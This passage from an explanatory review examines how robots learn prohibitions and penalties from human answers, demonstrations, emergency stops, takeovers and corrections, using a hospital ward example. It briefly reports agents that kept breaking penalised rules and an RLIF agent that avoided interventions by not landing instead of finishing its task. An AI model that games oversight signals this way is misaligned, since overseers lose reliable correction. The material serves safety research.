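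If answers about the ward were wrong at the rate for controversial questions, the 100-minute question would provide between 0.31 and 0.52 bits. If 1 per cent were wrong, it would provide about 0.9 bits. Which rate applies depends on how hard people find the question, since Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were less stable when people reported more difficulty. Most nurses would probably find it easy to decide whether to wake some patients to save 100 minutes on a blood delivery, but not a nurse whose penalty is about 90 minutes. These figures also leave out any mistake that a person makes consistently. Few of the changed answers seem to have been accidental, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

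Asking again helps if the errors are independent. Even when a quarter of answers are wrong, three refusals in a row at 100 minutes raise the probability of "forbidden" from 0.57 to 0.97. The calculation fails if the nurse has misunderstood the question and gives the same wrong answer each time, or if the nurse's priorities shift between occasions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that the weights many people put on the patients' features varied considerably from session to session.

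The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose that everyone for whom the ward is forbidden refuses at 100 minutes, but so do a quarter of the people who only dislike entering it. The question then provides 0.56 bits, three times as much as when a quarter of all answers are wrong, because a yes still shows for certain that the ward is not forbidden. A refusal is weaker evidence and raises the probability of "forbidden" only to 0.84.

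A robot can take all this into account when it chooses a question, as long as its model allows some questions to be harder than others. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes expected information gain as a balance between how much a correct answer would reveal and how confidently the person can give one. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared choosing questions by information gain with volume removal, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. Each participant answered fifteen questions chosen by each method. In both simulated tasks, people significantly preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

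### Why refusals never remove all doubt

In the table, a refusal at 100 minutes makes the robot certain that the ward is forbidden only because it assumed that no penalty exceeds 64 minutes. If it also considers a penalty of 256 minutes, as likely as each of the others, the value of the 100-minute question falls from 0.985 to 0.56 bits. A refusal then leaves a 1/6 probability that the ward is only dispreferred.

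By the earlier rule, a refusal makes the robot certain that a state is forbidden only if the robot assigns no probability to a finite penalty larger than the detour. A robot that sets no upper limit on the penalty always assigns some probability to one that large, so some doubt remains after every refusal, however long the detour. If people answer without error, many refusals reveal no more than the one with the longest detour.

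The doubt can also shrink very slowly. Suppose the possible penalties are 1, 4, 16, 64 minutes and so on without end, each half as likely as the one before. Starting from even odds, a refusal at 100 minutes makes "forbidden" 16 times as likely as "dispreferred", and one at 1,000 minutes makes it 32 times as likely. Each doubling of the odds requires a detour four times as long. To reach a million to one, the robot would have to ask about a detour of more than half a million years.

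### How many answers a search needs

If the penalty is no more than 500 minutes, the halving search described earlier finds it with nine questions, but that search can't recover from a wrong answer. A search that tolerates errors never rules out a value completely. It asks about the middle of its current probability distribution, then raises the probabilities on the side the answer supports and lowers the others.

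When each answer is wrong with probability e, the most it can reveal is

C = 1 − h(e)

bits, which is 0.53 for 10 per cent errors and 0.19 for 25 per cent. Finding one value among n takes log₂ n bits, so the search needs about log₂ n / C answers. Gretta and Price prove that this is nearly the best possible for large n, and that a search can get close to it even when the error rate varies from question to question. For 500 values the formula gives 17 answers at 10 per cent errors and 48 at 25 per cent. These figures leave out the extra answers needed to be confident of the result. With a formula from the 1970s that Gretta and Price quote, 95 per cent confidence takes about 31 answers on average at the lower error rate and 79 at the higher one.

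*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) brought this approach to whole reward functions. The learner has a finite list H of candidate rewards. It looks for a state where the candidates disagree about the best action, asks the demonstrator what to do there, and updates the candidates' probabilities. After t questions,

P(wrong reward) ≤ |H| · (1 − λ)ᵗ

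where |H| is the number of candidates and λ measures how much the learner gains from each question. The chance of picking the wrong reward therefore falls below δ once t is at least (1/λ) · ln(|H| / δ). The number of candidates matters little, since it enters through a logarithm. The error rate matters much more. With 500 candidates, two possible actions and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 93 questions when 10 per cent of answers are wrong and 275 when 25 per cent are, even with the most favourable values for everything else.

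The guarantee requires an arrangement of the states in which neighbouring groups differ under only one candidate, which is impossible if the candidates include every possible policy. The learner then can't generalise from one state to another and has to ask about every state. If several actions can be equally good, λ may be zero, and the bound then gives no guarantee. In the experiments, the learner had 500 candidates, always including the true reward, and a demonstrator who was wrong 10 per cent of the time. On small random problems, its way of choosing questions did slightly better than two others.

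Before asking its first question, the method discards one of any two candidates that recommend the same actions in every state, because no answer about those states could separate them. A prohibition and a penalty that outweighs even the longest detour in the hospital are two such candidates, so the method keeps only one. The robot may therefore have lost the true one by the time it moves to a different hospital.

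### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

People can also give feedback that carries much more information than a yes or no. A demonstrated route past ten junctions, with four exits at each, could convey up to 20 bits. But no feedback can convey more than 0.985 bits about the ward's type, because that is all the information the robot lacks about it.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare four kinds of feedback by how far each narrows down the possible rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes travelled and ward entries. Let θ be the list of weights and Φ the discounted total of each feature along a route. If people never err, every piece of feedback implies one or more inequalities of the form

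θ · (Φ(better route) − Φ(worse route)) ≥ 0

Each inequality rules out half the space of possible weights, the half on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The kinds of feedback differ in which routes they compare and how many inequalities they produce.

| Feedback | What the person compares | Cuts per piece of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The action taken at each place visited, with every alternative there | Many |
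| Comparison | Any two routes | One |
| Correction | The robot's route, with a better one from the same start | One |
| Emergency stop | Halting and staying put, with carrying on along the same route | One |

Larian and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights θ that satisfy every inequality, with θ limited to a length of at most one. In a small grid with two features, five demonstrations left the least ambiguity, followed by five comparisons, five corrections and five emergency stops. Demonstrations did best because each one imposes many inequalities at once, and even a single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of possible weights.

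With unlimited feedback, the order from most to least informative becomes comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations show that the best route beats its alternatives, but they never show which of two inferior routes is worse. For example, a nurse who always walks around both the ward and the kitchen does not show which one to prefer if the corridor is closed. Comparisons can rank any two routes, including those with different starting points, which corrections cannot rank. Emergency stops reveal only how the person weighs features that occur on the route being judged. Larian and colleagues prove that all possible comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than all possible feedback of any other single kind, if that other kind leaves at least one ranking open.

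They also repeated the test with budgets from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, drawing 100 random sets for each. Demonstrations left the smallest volume at every budget. Comparisons came close from about 15 onwards, but would overtake demonstrations only beyond 20. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more ambiguity remaining.

### When one building is not enough

Some ambiguity remains after all four kinds of feedback. Suppose the only way into the ward is through a noisy fire door. Staff who avoid that route may object to the ward or to the door. Staff who would take a ten-minute detour to avoid the ward but don't mind the door would make the same choices as staff who would take that detour to avoid the door but don't mind the ward. No demonstration, comparison, correction or stop in that building could distinguish the two cases, but feedback from a second building where the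 ward has a quiet door could.

Larian and colleagues prove this in general. Take two environments with the same features and the same true weights θ*, where some difference between routes in the second is not a combination of differences in the first. Then some incorrect weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second. The proof uses a direction u in which the weights can change without affecting any comparison in the first environment. In the example, u increases the dislike of the ward and decreases the dislike of the door by the same amount. The weights θ* + εu therefore fit all feedback from the first building, but if ε is large enough, they reverse at least one choice in the second.

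To see how common such differences are, the researchers sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid. The remaining ambiguity varied widely between layouts, even though each learner saw every optimal demonstration.

They then built a teaching program called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching. It lists all the inequalities that feedback in the training environments could produce, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new ones. It chooses individual pieces of feedback within the selected environments in the same way. They compared this method with the same amount of feedback spread at random. Each test used 50 environments, 10 of them not used for teaching, and they repeated each test ten times.

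In six-by-six grids, rewards learned from the chosen feedback led to optimal behaviour in the new environments for every kind of feedback, while random feedback led to substantially worse behaviour. A second set of environments contained lava, with weights of −8 for standing on it, −2 for standing next to it, −1 for each unit of distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. The chosen feedback again left almost no loss in the new environments, although emergency stops did less well than the other kinds in a map of results for all 50 layouts. Stops were also the least efficient, requiring feedback from an average of 12 lava environments, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

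Emergency stops did better than comparisons with random feedback in the lava environments. The simulated stops mostly came just before the agent entered lava, whereas two randomly chosen routes seldom differed in how much lava they crossed. So feedback that reveals little in general can still be useful if it tends to come at the most important places.

The teaching program has access to the true reward and uses it to select feedback. A robot trying to learn the reward can't do that, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what a small amount of feedback can achieve. The feedback in these experiments also contained no mistakes, and Larian and colleagues name noisy human feedback as a problem for future work.

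All the rewards in this work are linear, and none of the environments contains a hard constraint. Lava with a weight of −8 is only dispreferred, since an agent would cross it if the detour were bad enough. A prohibition can't be written as a set of weights. If the weights are −1 per minute and −w per ward entry, scaled to a length of one, increasing w pushes the weight on time towards zero. In the limit, the robot never enters the ward, but the time it takes no longer affects its reward.

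This makes volume a misleading measure of how much the robot has learned about the type. If a nurse prefers shorter routes but refuses to enter the ward to save 100 minutes, the remaining weights form a wedge with an angle of about 0.6 degrees. The answer has removed more than 99.8 per cent of the original ambiguity by volume, but the wedge still contains every penalty above 100 minutes, and a prohibition is still possible too. Volume also depends on the units. With time in hours instead of minutes, the same refusal leaves a wedge of 31 degrees.

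The theorem about single environments should carry over, since adding prohibitions to the possible explanations can only increase the ambiguity. The ranking of demonstrations and comparisons probably doesn't carry over, at least for small budgets. A demonstrator chooses the best available route, so a demonstration can't show that they would accept a detour longer than the longest one in the building. In a comparison, the robot can ask about the ward route and any other route it could physically take, including one that circles the car park for 100 minutes. One such comparison would reveal more about the type than any number of demonstrations with a four-minute detour.

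### Searching for constraints by exploring

When the unknown is a constraint rather than a reward, the available bounds are on the number of visits to states. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2025) consider a learner that knows the task reward but not the constraint, the expert's policy or where each action leads. As it explores, the learner sees where its action took it from each state it visits and what the expert would have done there. From these observations it estimates the set of cost functions that could explain the expert's behaviour.

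Like the cost-learning method described earlier, their method infers that any path that earns more reward than the expert's must break a constraint. Yue, Li and Liu point out that a path that earns the same or less may or may not break one. If the route through the ward is no quicker than the route around it, the robot can't tell whether staff stay out because the ward is forbidden.

They propose two ways to explore. The simpler one, BEAR, directs the learner to wherever its possible error about the cost is largest. The 2024 version of the paper proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, it needs at most on the order of

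σ² · S · A / ((1 − γ)² · ε²)

samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the accepted error. Halving that error quadruples the bound. The factor σ² grows as the smallest non-zero difference in reward between an untaken action and the expert's behaviour shrinks, roughly with its inverse square, much as the bound for Adaptive Constraint Learning grows near the limit. It also depends steeply on how far ahead the learner plans. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the whole bound about a million times larger.

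The other method, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal. Its upper bound on the number of samples needed is never worse than BEAR's and can be much smaller, especially when the constraint allows few violations. The researchers don't establish the minimum number of samples needed. In four gridworlds where 5 per cent of moves were random, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies they tested.

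Neither bound gives the number of answers needed to tell a forbidden state from a dispreferred one, because this learner also treats whatever the known reward doesn't explain as a constraint.

In two of the four gridworlds, some constraints also stayed hidden however long the learner explored, because those forbidden cells made no difference to the expert's best path. A forbidden ward at the end of a corridor that leads nowhere else would go unnoticed in the same way, until a new door at the ward's far end made it a shortcut.

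## What does it show when a person stops the agent or takes over?

If a hospital robot is wrong about the ward, a nurse pressing its stop button may reveal the mistake. The robot didn't request this feedback, and the nurse may have had only a second to decide.

The usual model of a stop comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, who treat many kinds of feedback as a choice among options, each corresponding to something the robot could do. With a stop button, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the route so far, followed by standing still until the end of the task. Doing nothing corresponds to the route the robot was about to take. Under noisily rational choice,

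P(stop) = exp(β · r(halted)) / [exp(β · r(halted)) + exp(β · r(continued))]

A person who never makes mistakes stops the agent only if the route that ends with the stop is at least as good as the one that continues. The model therefore treats a stop as a preference between the two routes.

Suppose the robot is at the ward door with a delivery worth V minutes. Going through the ward earns V − w and halting earns nothing, so the earlier formula for avoiding the ward applies, with V in place of the detour d. Stopping the robot is therefore equivalent to refusing to let it through the ward when the detour would take V minutes, and like any refusal, it sets only a rough lower bound on the penalty w.

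Even that depends on what the nurse expected to happen next. If the delivery is worth 30 minutes and the stop cancels it, then with β = 1 the stop favours a prohibition over a ten-minute penalty by almost 500 million to 1. But if the nurse meant to push the trolley round the ward, which would take four extra minutes, the stop favours a prohibition by only 1.0025 to 1. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot never observes the options the person had in mind, so it may assume the wrong ones.

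*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies emergency stops as supplementary feedback, which can't train a reward model by itself. This fits the comparison by Larian and colleagues, where emergency stops ranked low.

### What the circumstances of a stop could reveal

The robot can learn more about the type if it also records what was at stake and what happened next. As with questions, it is most useful to compare stops at low stakes with stops at high stakes, such as a stop on a trip with linen and one on a trip with urgent blood.

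It also matters whether the nurse lets the robot resume. A nurse who stops it, reads the label on the box and sends it on through the ward shows that the ward is not forbidden on that trip. If the nurse turns the robot round, the ward could be either forbidden or dispreferred. Researchers don't seem to have tested either of these clues.

They have studied the timing of stops. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a supervisor who looks ahead and is more likely to stop the agent if its present course leads to danger soon:

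P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α · E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)])

Here c is the cost of each future step, α is the supervisor's level of caution, and γ is the weight the supervisor gives to dangers further ahead. With α = 1, γ = 0.8 and a cost of 1 for entering the ward, the supervisor stops the robot 63 per cent of the time at the door but only 10 per cent ten steps away. If the cost is 10, the chance of a stop ten steps away rises to 66 per cent, so an early stop suggests a large cost.

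A stop could equally suggest a cautious supervisor. The formula contains the supervisor's caution α and the cost c only as a product, so someone ten times as cautious stops the robot exactly as often as someone who faces a danger ten times as great. A learner that assumes α = 1 when it is really 10 will estimate costs about ten times too high.

Poletti and colleagues describe the unknown as a safety constraint, but their learner subtracts the estimated cost from the reward and maximises the result. It therefore treats stops as evidence of a finite cost, and the robot would go through a forbidden ward for a valuable enough delivery. The size of that cost isn't a good guide to a dispreferred state either, because it depends on how readily the supervisor stops the robot, and nothing in the model ties it to the minutes of delay the supervisor would accept.

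In a simulation with one goal and five hazards, an agent given 100 rounds of feedback collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without any. The researchers also showed nine videos to 100 volunteers and asked whether and when they would stop the agent. In three of the four videos for which they report times, the model's stopping time was close to the typical volunteer's. This was a lenient test, because they tried several values of γ and needed only one to fit. Because the hazards were all of one kind, the test also can't show whether people stop an agent earlier for a forbidden state than for one they merely dislike.

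### When nobody presses the button

If the robot enters the ward and a nurse who is watching doesn't stop it, the ward is probably not forbidden on that trip. Not stopping the robot is like answering yes to a question, so it can reveal more than a stop does about whether the ward is forbidden or dispreferred. But a nurse who doesn't stop the robot may not have been watching.

If nobody stops the robot from entering a ward, that is evidence that the ward isn't forbidden, but the evidence is weak if staff rarely notice entries. Suppose that anyone who notices the robot entering a forbidden ward stops it, and that nobody would stop it on this trip if the ward were only dispreferred. If staff notice 80 per cent of entries, each entry without a stop divides the odds of "forbidden" by five. If they notice 5 per cent, it takes 45 such entries to divide the odds by ten. Both figures assume that staff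 miss entries independently. If the desk is empty all night, ten trips without a stop that night are no stronger evidence than one.

Poletti and colleagues record a trip as "safe-feedback" if the supervisor doesn't stop it, and their formula doesn't allow for a supervisor who looks away. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which describes a method for learning from people's reactions, includes a probability that appropriate feedback arrives at each step, because some people give feedback much more often than others. It also allows for people leaving before the agent has finished learning. If a robot didn't detect that its supervisor had left, it would count every later trip as approved.

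Silence is also risky to collect as evidence, because the robot has to enter a ward that may be forbidden. If it goes around the ward instead, the lack of a stop shows only that staff don't mind the detour.

### Blocking actions that are never acceptable

An early experiment avoided the ambiguity by deciding in advance what an intervention would mean. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds "unacceptable under any circumstances", not merely worse than another. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Saunders and colleagues therefore treat each intervention as a constraint.

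The researchers tested the idea on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and permanently took over the blocking. To avoid missing a catastrophe, the researchers set the network to block too much rather than too little.

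In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes under this scheme and still played well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it. The network trained on Pong also blocked every catastrophe by other agents, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

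For comparison, other agents received penalties but nobody blocked them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking the rule, but the agents never stopped breaking it. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad catastrophes were after avoiding them for a while, and had to cause more to relearn it. So even a penalty that is large enough in theory may not keep a learning agent out of a forbidden state.

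The scheme depends on overseers who block only what is never acceptable. Here the overseers were two of the researchers, who had chosen the catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. If a nurse used the same system to keep the robot from waking patients, the network would keep the robot out of the ward even when it was carrying urgent blood.

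The person also needs time to react, and the method worked on dangers that the agent could avoid at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues estimate that some other Atari games would take years of human oversight.

### Finding the unsafe part of a trip

People can also review a trip afterwards and label it safe or unsafe, so they don't have to react quickly. The learner then has to work out which part of an unsafe trip made it unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) present a method for an agent that knows its reward but not which states are unsafe. The evaluator sees a whole trip. The program cuts it into segments, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

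In principle, the chance that a segment is safe is the product of the chances for its states. For long segments this product falls to almost zero and training becomes unstable. The researchers therefore give every state the label of its segment. With enough data, the estimated chance that a state is safe becomes

p(safe) = safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances)

and the learner treats the state as unsafe if this is below one half. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so the learner always catches it if the labels are correct. A safe state may be blamed for its neighbours. Suppose the hospital robot passes through the lift lobby on 60 trips and goes on into the ward on 40 of them. If staff label whole trips, the lobby has a safe share of one third, and the robot starts to avoid it.

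Shorter segments reduce this error, but only labelling every state separately is guaranteed to remove it. Chirra and colleagues suggest that the error can also sustain itself, because an agent that overestimates the danger of a place stays away and never collects the feedback that would correct it. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) also addresses how to assign blame from sparse safety labels when the true definition of safety is unknown.

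To save the evaluator's time, Chirra and colleagues' program shows only trips that contain a minimum number of states unlike any it has already shown. The evaluator therefore gets fewer questions as the agent runs out of new places to visit. With about 2,000 trips to show, this did better than choosing trips at random or by the model's uncertainty. Across all tasks, the program showed between about 650 and 7,900 trips. The longest list came from a task with small obstacles, where each of the 1,000 steps in every trip needed a label, almost eight million in total. A script supplied the labels, using the true costs. A person giving one label per second without a break would have needed three months.

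In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the agent earned roughly 80 per cent or more as much as the best agent with known costs. The learned costs also transferred from a simple simulated robot to a four-legged one with no further feedback.

These labels can't show whether a state is forbidden. The researchers allowed no unsafe steps in seven of the tasks and a budget of 35 or 40 in the other four, but the evaluator answered the same question in all of them. The labels are treated as a constraint, and the designer chooses how strict it is. If staff call the robot's trip into a ward "unsafe", a budget of zero keeps the robot out even if the trip only woke the patients, while a budget of 40 lets it enter repeatedly even if the patients have no immune defences.

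Choosing trips by novelty doesn't help with this either. Once staff have labelled a trip through the ward, another one is no longer new. Unless the state includes the delivery's urgency, novelty gives the program no basis for showing the ward again when the stakes are higher.

### Learning to avoid being stopped

Another approach is to train the agent so that people stop it less often. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that gives the agent a negative reward whenever an intervention begins and so doesn't need to assume that the person's actions are nearly optimal.

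Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that an agent can learn to avoid interventions without learning its task. If a supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action, many policies avoid it, including useless ones. In their example, the supervisor intervened when a simulated spacecraft descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing.

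Their own method, RIFT, also gives the agent a reward of −1 for each stop, but adds a pull towards the agent's initial policy. As this pull becomes very weak, the best policy gives zero probability to any action that could lead to a stop, provided some policy can avoid stops altogether. The method therefore treats a stop as a constraint in the limit, although it uses a finite penalty in practice.

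This reading can be wrong even in their own experiments, where the usual simulated supervisor stops any action that is worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Suppose a nurse supervises a robot this way, with a limit of five minutes. Entering the ward carries a ten-minute penalty and the detour takes four minutes, so entering is six minutes worse and the nurse stops the robot. If the lift breaks down and the detour takes twenty minutes, entering is ten minutes better and the nurse would allow it. A robot that has learned never to risk being stopped there would still take the detour.

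Late reactions can mislead the learner as well. In Jeon and colleagues' model, a halted robot stays where it is. If a nurse stops the robot only once it is inside the ward, the model treats this as choosing to have it stand in the ward rather than carry on and leave. If each minute in the ward carries a penalty, the robot should infer that the penalty is small, which is the opposite of what the nurse meant.

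Pronovost and colleagues tested delayed stops in the landing task. RLIF landed successfully 62 per cent of the time when the stops came at once and 1 per cent when they came 32 steps late, while RIFT stayed at about 99 per cent. RIFT also succeeded 99 per cent of the time when the supervisor missed nine in ten of the steps that called for a stop. Unnecessary stops lowered its success rate more because they cut trips short and hid what would have come next. When a normal successful trip had a 99 per cent chance of an unnecessary stop, RIFT's success rate fell to 61 per cent.

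The RIFT experiments also included an overcautious supervisor who objected to some of the ways an expert would land. The agent trained with RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. A hospital robot might likewise learn to move slowly past the ward doors. That would be tolerable if the supervisor was too strict about speed, but less so if the robot also had to keep well away from the doors.

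Much of this robustness comes from the policy the agent starts with. When RIFT started from a policy that had learned only from stops, its success rate stayed at around 50 per cent. What the agent learns also depends on how the program records a stop. When a stop counted as the end of the task, the agent learned to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, because it lost all later reward each time it was stopped. A designer who records stops this way could unintentionally turn a mild objection into something close to a prohibition.

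All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

### When people step in because the robot is slow

Real people often intervene for another reason. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as lifting an object. They could take over whenever they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. The researchers recorded 24 training runs and used separately trained expert policies to judge each action.

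The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. On data held back for testing, a model based on recent progress identified 61 per cent of the takeovers, while a model based on the quality of single actions identified 45 per cent. Both gave many false alarms, with only about one in six of the first model's takeover predictions correct and about one in nine of the second's.

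These tasks contained no forbidden states, so the study shows that people intervene even without danger, but not how often they intervene because of it. It also casts doubt on simulated supervisors that react to single bad actions, including the one Pronovost and colleagues usually used in their experiments.

The participants' actions were sometimes poor. After one of them, an expert would have needed on average about three times as long to finish the task as after the best action. After an action from the prepared demonstrations, the expert would have needed about twice as long. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success. A robot that treated the participants' actions as the only acceptable ones would learn to copy some of their mistakes.

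Q-OIL therefore gives a small bonus to the person's actions during a takeover. It treats the takeover as a preference, a hint about what to try, and keeps the bonus from spreading to the states that led up to the takeover. In tests with four people supervising two simulated tasks, it learned more successfully than the other methods, including RLIF, and needed fewer interventions.

The same takeover lowers the agent's reward under RLIF and raises it under Q-OIL. If a nurse took over because the robot was stuck in a corridor, Q-OIL's approach would be better, since the corridor is fine. If the nurse took over to keep the robot out of a forbidden ward, Q-OIL would encourage the robot to take the nurse's route without recording that the ward is off limits. The bonus has less effect as takeovers become rarer, so the task reward would already have to include the rule against entering the ward.

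Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also treat a takeover as a preference, but extend it to future states. Their program shows the supervisor where a simulated car is predicted to be over the next second. If the supervisor takes over, the program assumes that the supervisor's action is better than the car's, both now and in the next few predicted states. This teaches the car about dangerous places before it reaches them.

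With real people supervising, the car reached its destination in 76 per cent of tests after 10,000 training steps, and people controlled it for 29 per cent of those steps. With the next best method, it reached its destination in 46 per cent of tests, and people were in control for 49 per cent of the steps. Applying the preference to four future states worked best. With more states, the person's present action was too often wrong for the predicted situation.

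The preference makes one action more likely than another without ruling either out, and the car has no task reward to weigh against it, so the preference is neither a prohibition nor a penalty. If the hospital robot learned this way, its behaviour when the detour grew to forty minutes would depend on how its network generalised from ordinary days. The method also doesn't separate danger from delay. In the experiments with a simulated supervisor, the supervisor took over if the predicted path led to a crash or if the car was too slow, and the program turned both into the same kind of preference.

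A robot could better distinguish takeovers that signal an objection from those that don't by taking its recent progress into account. Suppose a nurse who objects to the robot entering the ward always takes over at the door. A nurse who doesn't object still takes over there on 10 per cent of trips when the robot is moving normally, and on 60 per cent when it has been stuck for a minute. A takeover is then 10 times as likely from a nurse who objects as from one who doesn't if the robot was moving, but only 1.7 times as likely if it was stuck.

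## What does a correction reveal?

If a nurse pushes the robot away from the ward doors and lets it carry on, the push, unlike a stop, shows which way the robot should have gone. Several methods can quickly learn from such corrections which places people want a robot to avoid, but their designers decide in advance whether the robot should treat those places as forbidden or only as dispreferred.

### Learning a constraint from a direction

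Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections to learn a constraint. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which the robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first one and then plans again. The robot already knows the cost J of its task, such as time or energy. It has to learn a constraint g_θ(ξ) ≤ 0 on its plan ξ, where

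g_θ(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ)

Each φ is a feature of the plan, such as how close it comes to some point, and the r unknown weights θ determine where the limit lies. The first feature's weight is fixed at one, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would not move the limit.

The person gives only a direction, such as "left", and the method ignores the size of the push. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) had already used directions to learn costs in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*. They point out that a push of the wrong size can overshoot, and that the range of suitable sizes shrinks as the robot gets closer to the motion the person wants. Half of all possible directions are always suitable, however close the robot gets.

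When the robot plans, it doesn't apply the constraint directly. It minimises

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ))

The quantity −g is the safety margin, which is positive inside the limit and zero on it. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the second term grows without bound, so the best plan always stays inside the limit. The designer chooses γ. A small γ lets the robot go almost up to the limit when this helps with the task, and a larger γ keeps it further away.

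Xie and colleagues make two assumptions about a correction a. The first is that, on average, it lowers B under the constraint the person has in mind:

⟨a, ∇J⟩ + (γ / (−g_θ)) · ⟨a, ∇g_θ⟩ ≤ 0

Here ⟨a, ∇J⟩ is the rate at which the task cost changes as the plan moves in direction a, and ⟨a, ∇g_θ⟩ is the same rate for the constraint. The second assumption is that people correct the robot while its plan is still inside the limit, so that g_θ(ξ) < 0, since a correction after a violation comes too late. Once the first inequality is multiplied by the margin, both are linear in θ. Each correction therefore makes two flat cuts through the set of possible weights, and the robot discards any weights that violate either inequality.

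Suppose the robot must pass the ward doors and learn the minimum distance θ, in metres, to keep from them. Each extra metre adds a minute to the trip, and γ is 0.5. At a distance of x metres, B is x − 0.5 ln(x − θ), which is lowest when x = θ + 0.5. If the robot guesses that the minimum is 1 metre, it passes at 1.5 metres. A nurse then pushes it away from the doors. The first inequality gives θ ≥ 1 and the second gives θ < 1.5, so one push narrows θ to a range of half a metre.

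The first cut always goes exactly through the robot's current guess, which here is 1 metre. The robot's plan minimises B under that guess, so a small change to the plan in any direction leaves B level, which is the borderline case of the inequality.

This means the robot can control where the next cut will fall. If its guess is near the edge of the remaining set, a cut in an unlucky direction removes very little. A guess near the middle guarantees a larger cut, but there are several ways to define the middle. The centre of mass is very hard to compute exactly when there are many weights, and the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set doesn't guarantee how much a cut will remove. Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside, which convex optimisation can find quickly.

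### How many corrections are enough?

According to their analysis, a cut through this centre leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. The cuts never remove the weights that the person would accept. If those weights include a ball of radius ρ, the robot must therefore find an acceptable guess before the remaining volume falls below the ball's. This limits the number of corrections to

K = ln(τᵣ ρʳ / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

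where V₀ is the volume of the initial set and τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius one in r dimensions.

If the box has sides of length 2 and the ball has a radius of 0.1, then with two weights the box has an area of 4 and the ball an area of about 0.0314, so the set can shrink by a factor of about 127. If each correction removes at least half of the set, this takes at most 7 corrections. With five weights, the set can shrink by a factor of about 608,000, and each correction may remove only a fifth of it, so the limit is 60 corrections.

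The figure of 7 is unreliable because the ratio is wrong for two weights. A first correction can cut a square along its diagonal, leaving a triangle. A second cut, through the triangle's centre and parallel to one side, can leave five ninths of the triangle, which is more than half. With a single weight, as in the ward example, the ratio would mean that one correction leaves nothing.

Lecture slides by Boyd at Stanford University give the same ratio and show that the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. Cuts through the centre of mass leave at most 63 per cent however many weights there are. That would lower the limit for five weights from 60 to about 29, but finding the centre of mass is much harder.

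People may need far fewer corrections than the formula allows. In one of Xie and colleagues' games, a simulated drone had to learn 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Even if the acceptable weights included a ball of radius 10, the formula would allow about 1,200 corrections, but participants who succeeded needed only about 16.

The researchers also compared their method with two others on a simulated pendulum with two weights. Their method needed 11.8 corrections on average, while a method that treated the size of each correction as meaningful needed 240. The third method, which they adapted from the stop-feedback model of Poletti and colleagues, learned the wrong constraint when the simulated person made corrections well before the limit.

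### When the true constraint is outside the set

The limit on corrections assumes that the initial box contains the true constraint. If it doesn't, the corrections drive the robot's guesses towards the edge of the box. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining set then shrinks to zero volume on that edge. The proof is about infinitely many corrections, so the algorithm uses a practical check. After K − 1 corrections, it measures how far the guess is from the edge and reports a probable failure if the distance is very small. In one test, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box only extended to 0.8. The algorithm stopped after seven corrections, with its guess close to the edge.

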